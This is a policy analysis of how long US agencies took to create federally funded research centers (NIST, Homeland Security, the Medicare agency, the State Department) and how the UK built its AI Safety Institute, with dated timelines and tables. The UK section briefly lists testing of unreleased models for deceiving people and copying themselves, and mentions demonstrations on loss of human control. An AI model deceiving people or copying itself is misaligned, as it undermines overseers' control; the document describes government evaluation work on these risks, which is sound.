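NIST has renewed the FFRDC twice. The center's first five-year period ended in September 2019, and the contract data show that NIST has since extended the ordering period to September 2029. MITRE (2024) announced the latest five-year renewal in October 2024, after what it called a successful comprehensive review. MITRE is not a neutral judge of that review, but NIST did keep both the center and its operator. In 2025, NIST made a separate agreement with MITRE for AI work.

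Two five-year options remain.

### In-house first, FFRDC later

The Center of Excellence had existed for 941 days, about two years and seven months, when NIST awarded the FFRDC contract. It already had industry partners, federal staff, and projects under way in health care and energy. The 17-month procurement delayed only an expansion of this work.

The in-house center carried on during the procurement and after the award. In February 2014, two days before the presolicitation notice, its leaders celebrated a new agreement extending their collaboration with the state and county (Gallagher, 2014, *Collaborating with State and Local Leaders on Cybersecurity*). NIST spokeswoman Jennifer Huergo told the journalist Selinger (2014) that a core group of federal employees would remain and experts from the operator would join them.

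The existing center probably made the FFRDC quicker to create. It gave NIST people who could define the work, explain it to bidders and supervise the winner, which the FAR requires of a sponsor. It also meant that MITRE didn't have to find a building or recruit the first industry partners. An agency without such a center might need more than 17 months for the procurement, and would almost certainly take longer to get from the award to a first product.

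The people best able to plan the FFRDC were also running the in-house center, so planning took time away from that work. The center's acting director, deputy director and program manager all presented at the industry day. A small AI team that took on a similar procurement would have to give up some of its testing time.

The existing center may also have slowed the procurement in one respect, because NIST could let the request for proposals slip by half a year and the country would still have a cybersecurity center. An agency with nothing in place would have had a stronger reason to hurry, so NIST might have been able to finish in less than 17 months under more pressure.

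## Homeland Security's centers, 2002 to 2016

The Department of Homeland Security announced an operator for its first FFRDC 515 days after the law that required the center. It published its first public notice 289 days after the law and chose an operator 226 days later. NIST also took 515 days for its cybersecurity center, which no law required, but that count starts with its first public notice. Measured from the first notice, Homeland Security took less than half as long as NIST.

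The department's later record weakens the case that a statute makes an FFRDC much faster to create. In 2008 and 2009 it set up two more centers, neither required by law, in 336 and 267 days. The notice rule that the statute let it skip in 2003 would probably have added about a week at most.

### What the Homeland Security Act required

The Homeland Security Act became law on November 25, 2002, and dealt with FFRDCs in two sections, both codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Under section 312, the secretary "shall establish" a center called the Homeland Security Institute. Its duties could include finding weak points in the country's infrastructure and measuring whether security programs worked. Section 305 gives the secretary "authority to establish or contract with" one or more FFRDCs but does not require the secretary to use it.

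Section 312 set no deadline for opening the institute and provided no money for it. It required the institute to close three years after the Act took effect, in January 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security* (2003) noted a concern that this closing date would make it hard to recruit good people. When the department chose an operator, the institute had only 21 months left under the law, but the planned contract ran for four and a half years. Congress resolved this in October 2004 by giving the institute five years from its establishment.

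Even with the mandate, the department had to meet the FAR's conditions for a new center before it could ask for proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law allowed it to choose an operator without competition, but it held a competition anyway, as most civilian departments do. GAO later reviewed four departments that sponsor FFRDCs and found that only Defense consistently awarded the contracts without competition.

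The statute probably helped most by settling whether the center should exist. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, was arguing at the time that private companies could do much of the work of FFRDCs. NIST had to answer that objection in 2014 before it could go ahead, whereas Homeland Security could point to section 312. Homeland Security also had outside support for creating the center, since the Homeland Security Institute traced its origins to *Making the Nation Safer*, a 2002 National Research Council report.

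### The notices it skipped

The department almost certainly used the FAR's exemption for centers that a law requires. Its first public notice, the US Army Medical Research Acquisition Activity's *Homeland Security Institute* (2003), cited section 312 and described the center "as required by" the Act. It asked interested organizations to describe their experience in 400 words or fewer, without asking whether the center should be created.

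When the department acted without a mandate, it followed the notice rule closely. In 2005 it planned an FFRDC for research on biological attacks. The Department of Homeland Security (2005) published the first notice on April 18 and the third, *Office of Research and Development; Proposed Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2005), 93 days later. In 2008 it again planned three notices, this time for its systems engineering center, and cited section 305 as its authority.

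The exemption saved about six days at most. If the department had started a 90-day notice period on September 10, 2003, the day of its first notice, the period would have ended on December 9. The department expected to issue the request for proposals on about December 3. A cautious contracting officer might have delayed the request until the notice period ended. Issuing it on schedule would not have delayed the award, which was still more than four months away.

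### Where the 17 months went

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the Act to the first notice | November 25, 2002 to September 10, 2003 | 289 |
| Statements of interest | September 10 to October 30, 2003 | 50 |
| Finishing the request for proposals | October 30 to about December 3, 2003 | 34 |
| Bidding | About December 3, 2003 to January 18, 2004 | 46 |
| Evaluation, negotiation and announcement | January 18 to April 23, 2004 | 96 |

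More than half of the time passed before the department published anything about the center. The department didn't exist when the Act passed. In early 2003 it was absorbing 22 agencies and programs, so it was unlikely to prioritize a research institute that had no deadline for opening.

An Army contracting office in Frederick, Maryland, handled the procurement for the Department of Homeland Security. The office announced the coming request for proposals in *The Department of Homeland Security to Establish a Federally Funded Research* (2003), which gave January 18 as the response date. Using an experienced office probably saved months, since the new department would otherwise have had to build its own team of research contracting specialists. By 2008 the department was using its own procurement office.

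The stages after the first notice went quickly. Seven organizations submitted proposals, and the department evaluated them and announced a winner in 96 days. NIST took 113 days to do the same with three proposals. Homeland Security chose Analytic Services, a nonprofit research company known as ANSER. In the department's *Analytic Services Incorporated (ANSER) Named to Operate the Homeland Security Institute* (2004), Under Secretary Charles McQueary said that he was pleased to have established the center quickly and called it the government's first new FFRDC in nearly a decade. But the government had created at least one other in that time, when the Internal Revenue Service set up an FFRDC in 1998.

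After the award, ANSER still had to staff the research center. Government Executive's *Homeland Security creates independent research center* (2004) reported that ANSER was recruiting from universities and private companies a few days later, with a target of 120 full-time employees. Its chief operating officer, Carlos Marino, described "a fast and furious ramp up". The institute had $8.5 million for the five months left in the fiscal year, or about $20 million at an annual rate. The department expected some studies to take 30 days and others a year or more, so the institute could have finished a first short report by the summer of 2004 if ANSER hired analysts with the necessary security clearances in time.

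### Two centers in 2009

The institute's five-year life was due to end in April 2009, and the department planned two centers to follow it. One would take over the institute's studies, and the other would give technical help to officials buying large systems, such as border sensors or computer networks.

The systems engineering center was the newer idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* uses it to estimate how long a new FFRDC takes, and dates the first notice of intent to April 3, 2008. The department published its second notice, *Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (SEDI)* (2008), on May 7 and expected to award the contract in December. As of June, according to Defense Daily, it planned to issue the request for proposals in July and receive proposals in September.

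The request was at least four months late. Washington Technology's *Solicitation coming for DHS systems engineering R&D center* (2008) reported that the department published a draft in September and another on November 3, with comments due three days later. On March 5, 2009, the department announced that MITRE would run the center. It therefore issued the final request, took bids, evaluated them and agreed terms within about 119 days of the comment deadline, while NIST needed 170 days for the same steps.

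The studies center followed a similar course. The department announced the competition on June 11, 2008, and was still revising the request for proposals on November 30, when it posted *Homeland Security Studies and Anlaysis Institute Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2008). Bids were due on January 2, 2009. The department announced ANSER as the winner 62 days after that deadline, on the same day it announced MITRE's award. UPI (2009) reported both awards the next morning.

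The department most likely rushed because the old institute was about to close. The law required it to close five years after its establishment, about seven weeks after the March announcement. The department had already extended ANSER's contract past its planned end in 2008, but it couldn't have kept the institute open beyond April without another change in the law. The department also finished both awards within weeks of a change of administration, when officials often put off large decisions.

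The two contracts were funded differently. The department planned to give the studies center about $10 million a year in core funding for research that cut across the department. The systems engineering center would get no annual core funding and would depend on orders from the department's purchasing programs, for up to 300 staff-years of work annually. According to Defense Daily, MITRE could earn up to $443 million and ANSER up to $269 million over five years if the department used all four one-year options in each contract. A center without core funding can start as soon as it has a customer, but it has little money to study problems that no program office has asked about.

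The department also barred any organization from operating two of its FFRDCs, so that one center could check another's work. That rule has held, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics lists three Homeland Security centers in 2026, run by MITRE, RAND and a Battelle institute. The rule prevents the department from giving a new center to an organization that already runs one for it, which is often the easiest way to save time.

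### How much the mandate helped

| Center | Did a law require it? | First notice | Operator announced or contract awarded | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Institute | Yes | September 10, 2003 | April 23, 2004 | 226 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | No | April 3, 2008 | March 5, 2009 | 336 |
| Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute | No | June 11, 2008 | March 5, 2009 | 267 |
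| NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC | No | April 22, 2013 | September 19, 2014 | 515 |

The center with a mandate was the fastest of the four, but only by 41 days over the studies institute. Part of its lead comes from the timing of its first notice. The department had more than nine months between the Act and the notice to plan the center, and it was ready to request proposals 84 days after the notice. In 2008 the department published its notices first and then spent months on drafts, as NIST did in 2013. The count for the center with a mandate may therefore leave out some work that the other three counts include.

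The later stages give a fairer comparison because every agency had a finished request for proposals by then. The mandate made no visible difference in these stages. The department took about 142 days from the request to the announcement in 2004, and at most 119 days for the systems engineering institute in 2009.

A deadline seems to have mattered more than a mandate. With no deadline, the department waited over nine months to begin a center that Congress had ordered it to create, but it completed two competitions in under a year when the old institute was about to expire. One department is a small sample, and officials' greater experience by 2009 must account for some of the improvement. Still, a law requiring Commerce to create an AI evaluation center would probably save more time by setting an opening date and providing money than by removing the notice.

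The sunset clause also forced the department to hold a new competition and set up a formally new center, which did the same kind of work under the same operator. The journalist Biesecker wrote in March 2009 that the new studies institute would "essentially replace" the old one. The 267 days for the 2009 studies institute are therefore the time it took to replace a center that already had staff and projects. The systems engineering institute is better evidence of how long it takes to create a new center, although the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics describes the two centers together as replacements for the original.

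### RAND takes over in 2016

The department in turn replaced the studies institute with the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND operates. The official list of FFRDCs dates the center's creation to September 15, 2016. Defense Daily's *RAND Wins $495 Million DHS Support Contract* called the center new but also reported that it would replace the institute ANSER ran.

The center was legally a new FFRDC, but the department had mainly held a new competition for an existing role. The department had the same number of centers afterward, and one of them still did studies for its leaders. It said in its solicitation that the center "refocuses" the earlier work, so the mission did change somewhat. But the department didn't have to work out whether it needed a studies center or learn how to supervise one.

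By contrast, when the Institute for Defense Analyses took over the Science and Technology Policy Institute from RAND in December 2003, the center kept its name and its place on the list. An FFRDC's "creation" date can therefore mark the start of an entirely new organization, or only a new contract for familiar work. Using the list to estimate how long a new center takes requires checking what came before each entry.

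The 2016 competition was slower than those of 2009. The department issued the solicitation in the fall of 2015 and made the award nine to twelve months later, not counting any earlier notices. ANSER's 2009 contract covered only five years, even with all its options, so the department must have extended or replaced it to keep the institute open for the next two and a half years. As at NIST, officials had less reason to hurry because a center was already operating.

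Press reports on the three rounds of awards mention no bid protests, but they appeared within days of the announcements, when losing bidders still had time to file, so they can't rule out a protest. Any protest didn't change a winner, since ANSER ran both centers it won, MITRE still runs the systems engineering institute, and RAND still runs the Operational Analysis Center.

### What happens to the staff

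The department had no researchers of its own to carry over from one studies center to the next. This caused little difficulty in 2009 because ANSER, which had operated the old institute, would also operate the new one. Its analysts could move from one contract to the other without changing employer, and they kept their knowledge of the department and their contacts there.

The change in 2016 was riskier. ANSER's analysts could apply to RAND, but RAND didn't have to hire them, and ANSER had other work to offer the people it most wanted to keep. Projects still under way had to finish early, stay with ANSER for a time or pass to new people. RAND's long experience with other FFRDCs probably helped it start quickly, but it would still have had to learn what each office needed, and such knowledge is a large part of what a sponsor pays for in a long-term center.

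Since then the department has kept its operators. MITRE (2020) announced a five-year renewal of its contract for the systems engineering institute, through March 2025. Defense Daily's *DHS Sticks With RAND To Lead Homeland Security FFRDC* reported that the department later chose RAND again for the Operational Analysis Center, under a five-year contract worth up to $495 million. The studies role has had three names and two operators since 2004, while MITRE has run the systems engineering institute under one name since 2009.

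## The Medicare agency's center of 2012 and the State Department's plan of 2024

Federal agencies have created only six entirely new FFRDCs since 2000, about one every four years. The Medicare agency took 560 days to create one of them. In May 2024 the State Department announced plans for three, and 21 months later the official list of FFRDCs included none of them.

### Six new centers in 26 years

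The National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) and its 2016 edition, which has notes on closed centers, show ten additions since 2000.

| Date of creation | Center | Sponsor | Type of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2004 | Homeland Security Institute | Homeland Security | New |
| No date given; first notice in 2005 | National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center | Homeland Security | New |
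| March 5, 2009 | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | New |
| March 5, 2009 | Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute | Homeland Security | Replacement |
| October 1, 2009 | National Solar Observatory | National Science Foundation | Split from a larger observatory |
| September 2, 2010 | Judiciary Engineering and Modernization Center | US Courts | New |
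| September 27, 2012 | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services FFRDC | Health and Human Services | New |
| September 19, 2014 | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | New |
| September 15, 2016 | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | Replacement |
| October 1, 2016 | Green Bank Observatory | National Science Foundation | Split from a larger observatory |

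The two replacements took over a role that another Homeland Security center already had. The solar observatory had been an FFRDC until it merged into the larger observatory in 1984. No entirely new center joined the list between September 2014 and February 2026.

There may have been a seventh new center. The National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2005) covers fiscal 2004. Adding the centers created since then to those 36 and subtracting the ones that closed gives 40 for 2026, but the current list has 41, so the notes probably omit one addition.

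Agencies change operators much more often than they create centers. The notes list at least a dozen changes of operator since 2000, at laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Sandia, and about as many changes of name. Counting every unfamiliar name as a new center would greatly overestimate how often agencies create one. For example, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory was renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in December 2025.

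The government used to create and close FFRDCs more freely. Its Office of Education had more than a dozen in the late 1960s and phased them out by the end of fiscal 1972.

All six new centers went to organizations with FFRDC experience, four of them to MITRE. ANSER, which ran the Homeland Security Institute, had operated an FFRDC for the Air Force until fiscal 1977. The biodefense center's operator belongs to Battelle, which runs the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. There is therefore no example of how long a newcomer, such as a young AI research group, would need to win a contract and start work.

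### The Medicare agency's 560 days

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2011), which runs the two largest federal health insurance programs, posted its first notice on the government's contracting website on March 17. It wanted a center to help modernize its business processes and computer systems.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services approved the center on the same day, according to the Federal Register's *Announcement Notice; Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2012). The agency also notified the White House science office that month, so the approval didn't delay any later step.

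The agency published its three notices in the Federal Register over 62 days, on April 13, May 13 and June 14. It met the 90-day requirement only if the count starts from the website posting in March. The award came 533 days after the first Federal Register notice, which is the better figure to compare with NIST's 515 days.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and public comments | March 17 to July 5, 2011 | 110 | 20% |
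| Preparing the draft request for proposals | July 5 to November 21, 2011 | 139 | 25% |
| Consulting bidders and answering Congress | November 21, 2011 to March 29, 2012 | 129 | 23% |
| Issuing the final request, and bidding | March 29 to June 5, 2012 | 68 | 12% |
| Evaluation, negotiation and award | June 5 to September 27, 2012 | 114 | 20% |

These stages took about as long as NIST's. The Medicare agency took 114 days from the deadline for bids to the award, and NIST took 113. At both agencies, nearly half of the total time passed between the end of the comment period and the final request for proposals.

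Both agencies also expected to be much faster than they were. The Medicare agency said in the Federal Register's *Announcement of Notice; Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development* (2011) that it planned to post its request for proposals that summer. It repeated the forecast in its third notice, in mid-June. But it posted only a draft on November 21, and didn't release the final request until the following spring.

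### Congress asks for a fourth notice

Congress caused part of the delay. The spending law for fiscal 2012 required the agency to publish another notice explaining how the center would meet the FAR's conditions and how the agency would keep small businesses competitive and make the award and governance transparent. The acting administrator signed the notice on March 12, 2012, and the Federal Register published it 17 days later.

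Contractors had probably asked Congress to step in. The Medicare agency acknowledged hearing concerns from many contractors and their organizations, and contractors typically worry about small-business competition. NIST's opponents mostly wrote comments, which NIST could answer on its own schedule, whereas the Medicare agency had to satisfy a legal requirement.

In the notice, the agency said it had surveyed the existing FFRDCs and didn't believe any of them could meet all its needs. It was already buying advice from the center that the Internal Revenue Service sponsors, but that center's contract limited the work to modernizing information technology. The agency had also looked at several government-wide contracts and found no single suitable source. It said the companies on those contracts compete for other government business, which could compromise their objectivity.

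The agency's case was somewhat better than NIST's, because the agency could point to a specific limit it had encountered with an existing center. A critic could still object that the agency could have hired several firms instead of one. The FAR's test is whether existing sources can meet the need effectively, and it doesn't require a single source to meet all of it.

The agency also promised several controls:

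- a steering committee of senior officials to oversee the center and set its yearly goals
- a yearly audit of the operator's conflicts of interest
- a review by the department's small-business specialist before any contracting action under the FFRDC

The last of these would slow the center a little for as long as it existed, since every new task would need the review.

The delay from the fourth notice is hard to estimate. NIST took 97 days to get from its partial draft to its final request, while the Medicare agency took at least 129. If the agency would otherwise have matched NIST, Congress added a month or slightly more. The agency may also have used the time to improve the request, in which case the notice caused less delay.

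### The award to MITRE

The agency almost certainly issued the final request for proposals within three weeks of the fourth notice, because by April 18 it had set a deadline of June 5 (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2012). It kept changing the terms while bidders were writing, and issued a sixth amendment on May 31, five days before the deadline.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services awarded the contract to MITRE on September 27, 2012, with a ceiling of $1 billion. The two sides signed a first order for $11.96 million the same day, according to the trade publication GovConWire. The agency had asked bidders to propose terms for real tasks during the competition so that it could award those tasks together with the contract. Other sponsors could do the same to avoid any wait between choosing an operator and funding it.

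All four centers created through a contract award since 2010, including the replacement at Homeland Security, have creation dates in September, the last month of the federal fiscal year. Agencies often hurry to commit money before it expires at the end of the fiscal year. This deadline probably helped the Medicare agency finish, but it also means that an agency that isn't ready by September may wait much longer than a few extra weeks.

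The agency wanted the center to help with its duties under the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of March 2010. MITRE got the contract two and a half years after the law passed, so part of the work had already been waiting a long time.

MITRE still runs the center more than 13 years after the award. The agency renamed it the CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare in August 2013, and MITRE (2025) now calls it the Health FFRDC.

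### The State Department's plan for three centers

The State Department published its first notice on May 17, 2024. According to the Federal Register's *Proposed Establishment of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2024), it wanted three FFRDCs, each with its own area:

- Operational support would include advice on purchasing, budgeting, organizational structure and personnel management.
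- Emerging threats would include building models, prototypes and test facilities to try out new concepts and technologies.
- Information technology and cyber operations would include data processing, cloud services, systems engineering and finding threats to the department's networks.

The department took comments until August 15, 90 days after the notice. It expected to post one or more requests for proposals in the summer of 2024. NIST and the Medicare agency had also planned to post theirs in summer, and each missed that forecast by at least six months.

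The State Department's plan was ambitious because no agency had created more than two FFRDCs at once since 2000, and the department had no FFRDC of its own to learn from. *State Department Seeks Comments on Proposed Federally Funded R&D Centers* (Edwards, 2024) linked the plan to a new approach to purchasing under Michael Derrios, the department's senior procurement executive.

The department would also have had trouble showing that no existing source could do the work, because many firms sell advice on personnel management, cloud services and purchasing. NIST's best answer to the same objection was that its operator would see competing companies' confidential designs. That answer would apply to some of the State Department's cyber work but hardly to advice on its organizational structure. In the notice, the department asked the public to identify existing private or public capabilities it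 should consider, so it was evidently still open to evidence on this question.

Politics may have hurt the plan too. The department justified the centers partly by quoting Secretary of State Antony Blinken's introduction to a strategic plan for 2022 to 2026. A new administration with its own priorities took office eight months after the notice, and its officials had little to gain from finishing a project they hadn't started.

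### What the list can show about the plan

The State Department isn't among the 12 sponsors that Gallo counts as of February 2026, so it very likely had not awarded a contract for any of the three centers by then. Its absence from the list doesn't prove that it had cancelled the plan.

Because the list depends on sponsors' reports, a center can exist without appearing on it. The extreme case is a center that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs for the National Security Agency. It has existed since 1956, but the Defense Department didn't add it to the list until October 1995.

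Recent sponsors have been much quicker to get their centers on the list. The Homeland Security Institute was on it within ten months of its creation. For the Medicare and NIST centers, the creation date on the list is the date of the contract award. MITRE also did not include a State Department center among the six FFRDCs it said it was running in December 2025. This is only weak evidence that the center had not been created, since another organization could have won the contract, but MITRE has won most of the new centers since 2000.

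The list is even weaker evidence of whether a center has been approved. The health secretary approved the Medicare center 560 days before the creation date on the list. A secretary of state could likewise have approved the three centers at any time after May 2024 without the approval appearing there.

The department could also have been slow. At least 625 days passed between its notice and February 2026. That is longer than any of the completed procurements described so far, but only 65 days longer than the Medicare agency's, and running three competitions at once instead of one could easily add two months.

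### The plans missing from the averages

Most estimates of how long an FFRDC takes to create, including the one by the Federation of American Scientists, are based on centers that now exist. They leave out plans that stalled, so they make the expected wait look shorter than it is.

The three Homeland Security centers took 226, 267 and 336 days to go from first notice to choice of operator. NIST's center took 515 days and the Medicare agency's took 560. The average is 381 days and the median is 336.

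The State Department's plan belongs in this sample as a censored case, one whose final duration is unknown. If the department made no award before February 2026, the wait has lasted at least 625 days. The average for the six cases is then at least 421 days, and it could be far higher.

The median is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest case eventually takes. With the State Department included, the median rises from 336 days to about 426. If its plan counts as three cases, one for each proposed center, the median rises to about 538 days. Counting it once seems fairer because the three centers shared a notice, a sponsor and probably an outcome.

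If the department has abandoned the plan, an average wait no longer makes sense, because that plan's wait has no end. A better measure is how many plans produced an operator within a given time. Three of the six did so within a year, and five within 19 months.

An agency whose plan fails might also start again. Suppose one plan in six fails, each failure wastes 625 days, and each success takes the average of 381 days. The agency would average 0.2 failures before a success, which adds 125 days. The expected wait would be 506 days, about a third longer than the average for completed centers.

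The failure rate in that example is based on a single plan that may not have failed, so the 506 days are only an illustration. The direction of the error is much more certain, because even if the State Department eventually opens all three centers, they will have taken longer than any of the five completed cases.

The true failure rate could be higher than one in six, because NSF's list has notes on centers that closed but not on those that agencies proposed and never created. A researcher could estimate the rate by finding every first notice in the Federal Register since 2000 and checking which ones led to a contract. That count would still miss plans that officials dropped before publishing anything.

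## The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023, one week after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it. The institute was largely a new name for a taskforce that had been hiring since the summer, so its speed is better measured from April 24, 2023, when the government committed £100 million to the taskforce. From then, the launch took 192 days and the first published test results took about 13 months. NIST needed almost 17 months just to choose an operator for its cybersecurity FFRDC.

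### A taskforce that changed its purpose

The government first announced the taskforce in March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defense strategy. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the funding in April and was mainly about putting AI to use. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety mattered partly because businesses and the public would need to trust the technology before they adopted it.

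The emphasis had changed by June 18, eight weeks later, when the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as the taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of a global summit later that year. When the institute opened in November, it took over only the taskforce's research and testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work on public services and on building up British AI.

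British ministers needed only to announce new priorities to change the institute's direction. This would have been harder with an FFRDC, because its sponsor would have had to go through the creation steps again.

The change also makes the starting date debatable. April 24 is the natural choice because the government committed the money that day, but a reader interested only in AI testing could reasonably start on June 18, which would shorten every interval by 55 days. Starting from the March announcement instead of April 24 would add about six weeks to each interval.

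| Milestone | Date | Days from April 24, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed | April 24, 2023 | 0 |
| Chair named | June 18, 2023 | 55 |
| First research team at work | By September 7, 2023 | 136 at most |
| Demonstrations at the summit | November 1, 2023 | 191 |
| Institute launched | November 2, 2023 | 192 |
| Tests of unreleased models under way | By February 5, 2024 | 287 at most |
| First published test results | May 2024 | About 390 |
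| Survival of a change of government | July 2024 | About 440 |

### From one researcher to thirty

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in May that the technology was too complicated for anyone in government to get right.

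The taskforce hired researchers and measured its progress by their combined years of experience in frontier AI. Its first progress report, on September 7, gave a total of more than 50 years, up from three in June (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its second, on October 30, gave a total of 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

This measure is rather flattering, because a handful of senior people can have 50 years of experience between them, and the total doesn't show how many worked full time. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, joined to help plan the research before the summit.

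In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 in May. The institute had therefore assembled a small research group in less than a year, but it was still well short of its target.

Pay was the main obstacle to hiring. In October the taskforce admitted that it couldn't match AI companies on compensation, and it called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge. It offered them the chance to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. It also let academics stay at their universities, and it took some people for a few months and others on loan from other organizations. Anyone interested could fill in an online form.

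Those terms attracted at least some people who had very good alternatives. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024.

The UK's experience weakens but doesn't refute one argument for an FFRDC, that a government can't hire machine-learning researchers on government terms. A mission that attracted the first thirty researchers may not attract two hundred more. London also has a large pool of AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind is there. NIST would recruit in a different market and under different personnel rules.

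### Ordinary rules and a direct line to the prime minister

Legally, the taskforce was part of the department, though it called itself a start-up inside government. The department's most senior civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, and its ministers answered to Parliament. The Treasury applied the same controls as it did to the department's other spending. New appointees had to follow the usual conflict-of-interest policy, and none of these arrangements required a new law.

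The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented its plans for the institute to Parliament in November, in a policy paper rather than a bill (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). By then, the taskforce already had a chair, a research team and an advisory board.

The taskforce had unusual priority. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government modeled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and promised it the same "agility and delegated authority". Sunak also moved one of his own senior aides, Ollie Ilott, to run it. Ilott had led the prime minister's domestic private office and had worked on COVID strategy, so he knew which officials could get a stalled decision made. This support probably saved more time than any exemption from the rules could have. It is also hard to copy, because a prime minister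 can give this much attention to only a few projects at once.

Hogarth was hardly free of bureaucracy. In May 2024 he left readers to guess at the "difficulties and bureaucracy" the institute had overcome.

Hogarth's appointment raised possible conflicts of interest, which take longer to address in a competition to run an FFRDC. He had invested in technology companies, some of which he might have to test. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models (the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT) or safety tools for those models, and the government put safeguards in place from the start of his role. The government had to settle these matters with only one person, whereas an FFRDC's sponsor has to examine the other business of every organization that bids.

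It also helped that the government committed the £100 million 55 days before it named a chair, so Hogarth could start hiring when he arrived. An FFRDC's operator has to wait until the sponsor puts money on the contract. In November the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. The promise helped with recruiting but didn't bind later governments.

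The taskforce didn't have to buy its own supercomputer either. At first it worked with the prime minister's data science team to get computing power, and the institute later had priority access to a £300 million national network of AI computers.

### Eleven partners in four months

The taskforce also used outside organizations that already knew how to test models. On September 7 it announced an initial group of partners, including the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to check, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt. By October 30 the taskforce had 11 partners, including RAND, and by February 2024 the institute had more than 20.

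The taskforce didn't explain in its progress reports how it chose these organizations, what it paid them or what kind of contracts they signed. It called all of them partners, but their arrangements were quite different. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, joined the taskforce on secondment. The taskforce said in September only that it would be "engaging" with RAND and the safety group Redwood Research. Some of the partnerships may have involved no payment.

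The taskforce probably moved fast by making many small agreements that didn't need an open competition. Under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, then in force, most requirements applied only to contracts above a set value. The regulations also exempted research services unless the buyer both paid the full cost and kept all the benefits for its own use. Safety research that the government planned to share could well have qualified for this exemption. This is an inference from the rules, and only the contracts could confirm it.

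Whatever the legal route, the taskforce had an easier choice than an FFRDC's sponsor. A sponsor picks one organization to run a center for five years or more, so any serious bidder that loses has a lot at stake and a reason to protest. The taskforce could add partners one at a time, and choosing one didn't shut out the others. In September it invited more organizations to get in touch.

This approach added to the work of the small team in Britain, which had to coordinate 20 partners while also hiring researchers and building tests. In an FFRDC, the operator would handle that coordination.

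### A deadline that nobody could move

The government had invited other countries and the leading AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, so Sunak could hardly postpone it to give his taskforce more time. In its September report, the taskforce noted that the summit was just eight weeks away and appealed for more experts to join.

The taskforce's own measure, its researchers' combined experience, grew by about 47 years in the 11 weeks after Hogarth arrived and by about 100 in the next seven, just before the summit. From November to January it grew by only 18, to 168 years. Two prominent members were leaving or stepping back by then, which explains some of the slowdown, but the summit deadline must have caused much of the earlier rush. Homeland Security had similarly hurried before its old institute expired in 2009.

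The summit also gave companies a reason to cooperate. Nine leading AI companies agreed there to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. A new unit of about 20 researchers would have had trouble getting that commitment without the summit.

Part of the team the taskforce built for the summit didn't stay. Krueger returned to academic work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whose appointment the taskforce had announced in late October, had agreed by February to work with the institute in other ways. Hogarth described the months after the summit as a time to consolidate the team around its core research. That seems fair, but it also suggests that the testing institute needed a somewhat different team from the one that suited the summit.

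### Demonstrations, tests and results

The taskforce's researchers gave a series of ten-minute demonstrations on the first day of the summit, covering four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. The taskforce presented the demonstrations as the first results of its research program and hoped they would raise awareness among the delegates.

On a generous reading, these demonstrations were the first usable output, 191 days after the funding announcement. But they were meant to show officials what could go wrong with AI in general, and a government could not use them to determine whether a particular new model was dangerous. Two days before the summit, the taskforce was still working with companies to secure the special access to models that the companies had promised in June.

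The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* made testing new models before their release the institute's first task. It also announced a partnership with the US institute, which the American government unveiled the same week. By February 5, 2024, the institute had begun testing unreleased models. It looked at four things:

- whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a chemical or biological one
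- how a model affected its users and society
- what a model could do when acting partly on its own, including deceiving people or copying itself
- how well a model's safeguards stood up to attack

The institute didn't publish results from those tests at the time. In the early 2024 Budget, the Chancellor announced that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. A confidential test can still be useful to the government and the developer, so February 2024 is probably the best date for the institute's first usable output. That is at most 287 days after the funding announcement and 95 days after the launch.

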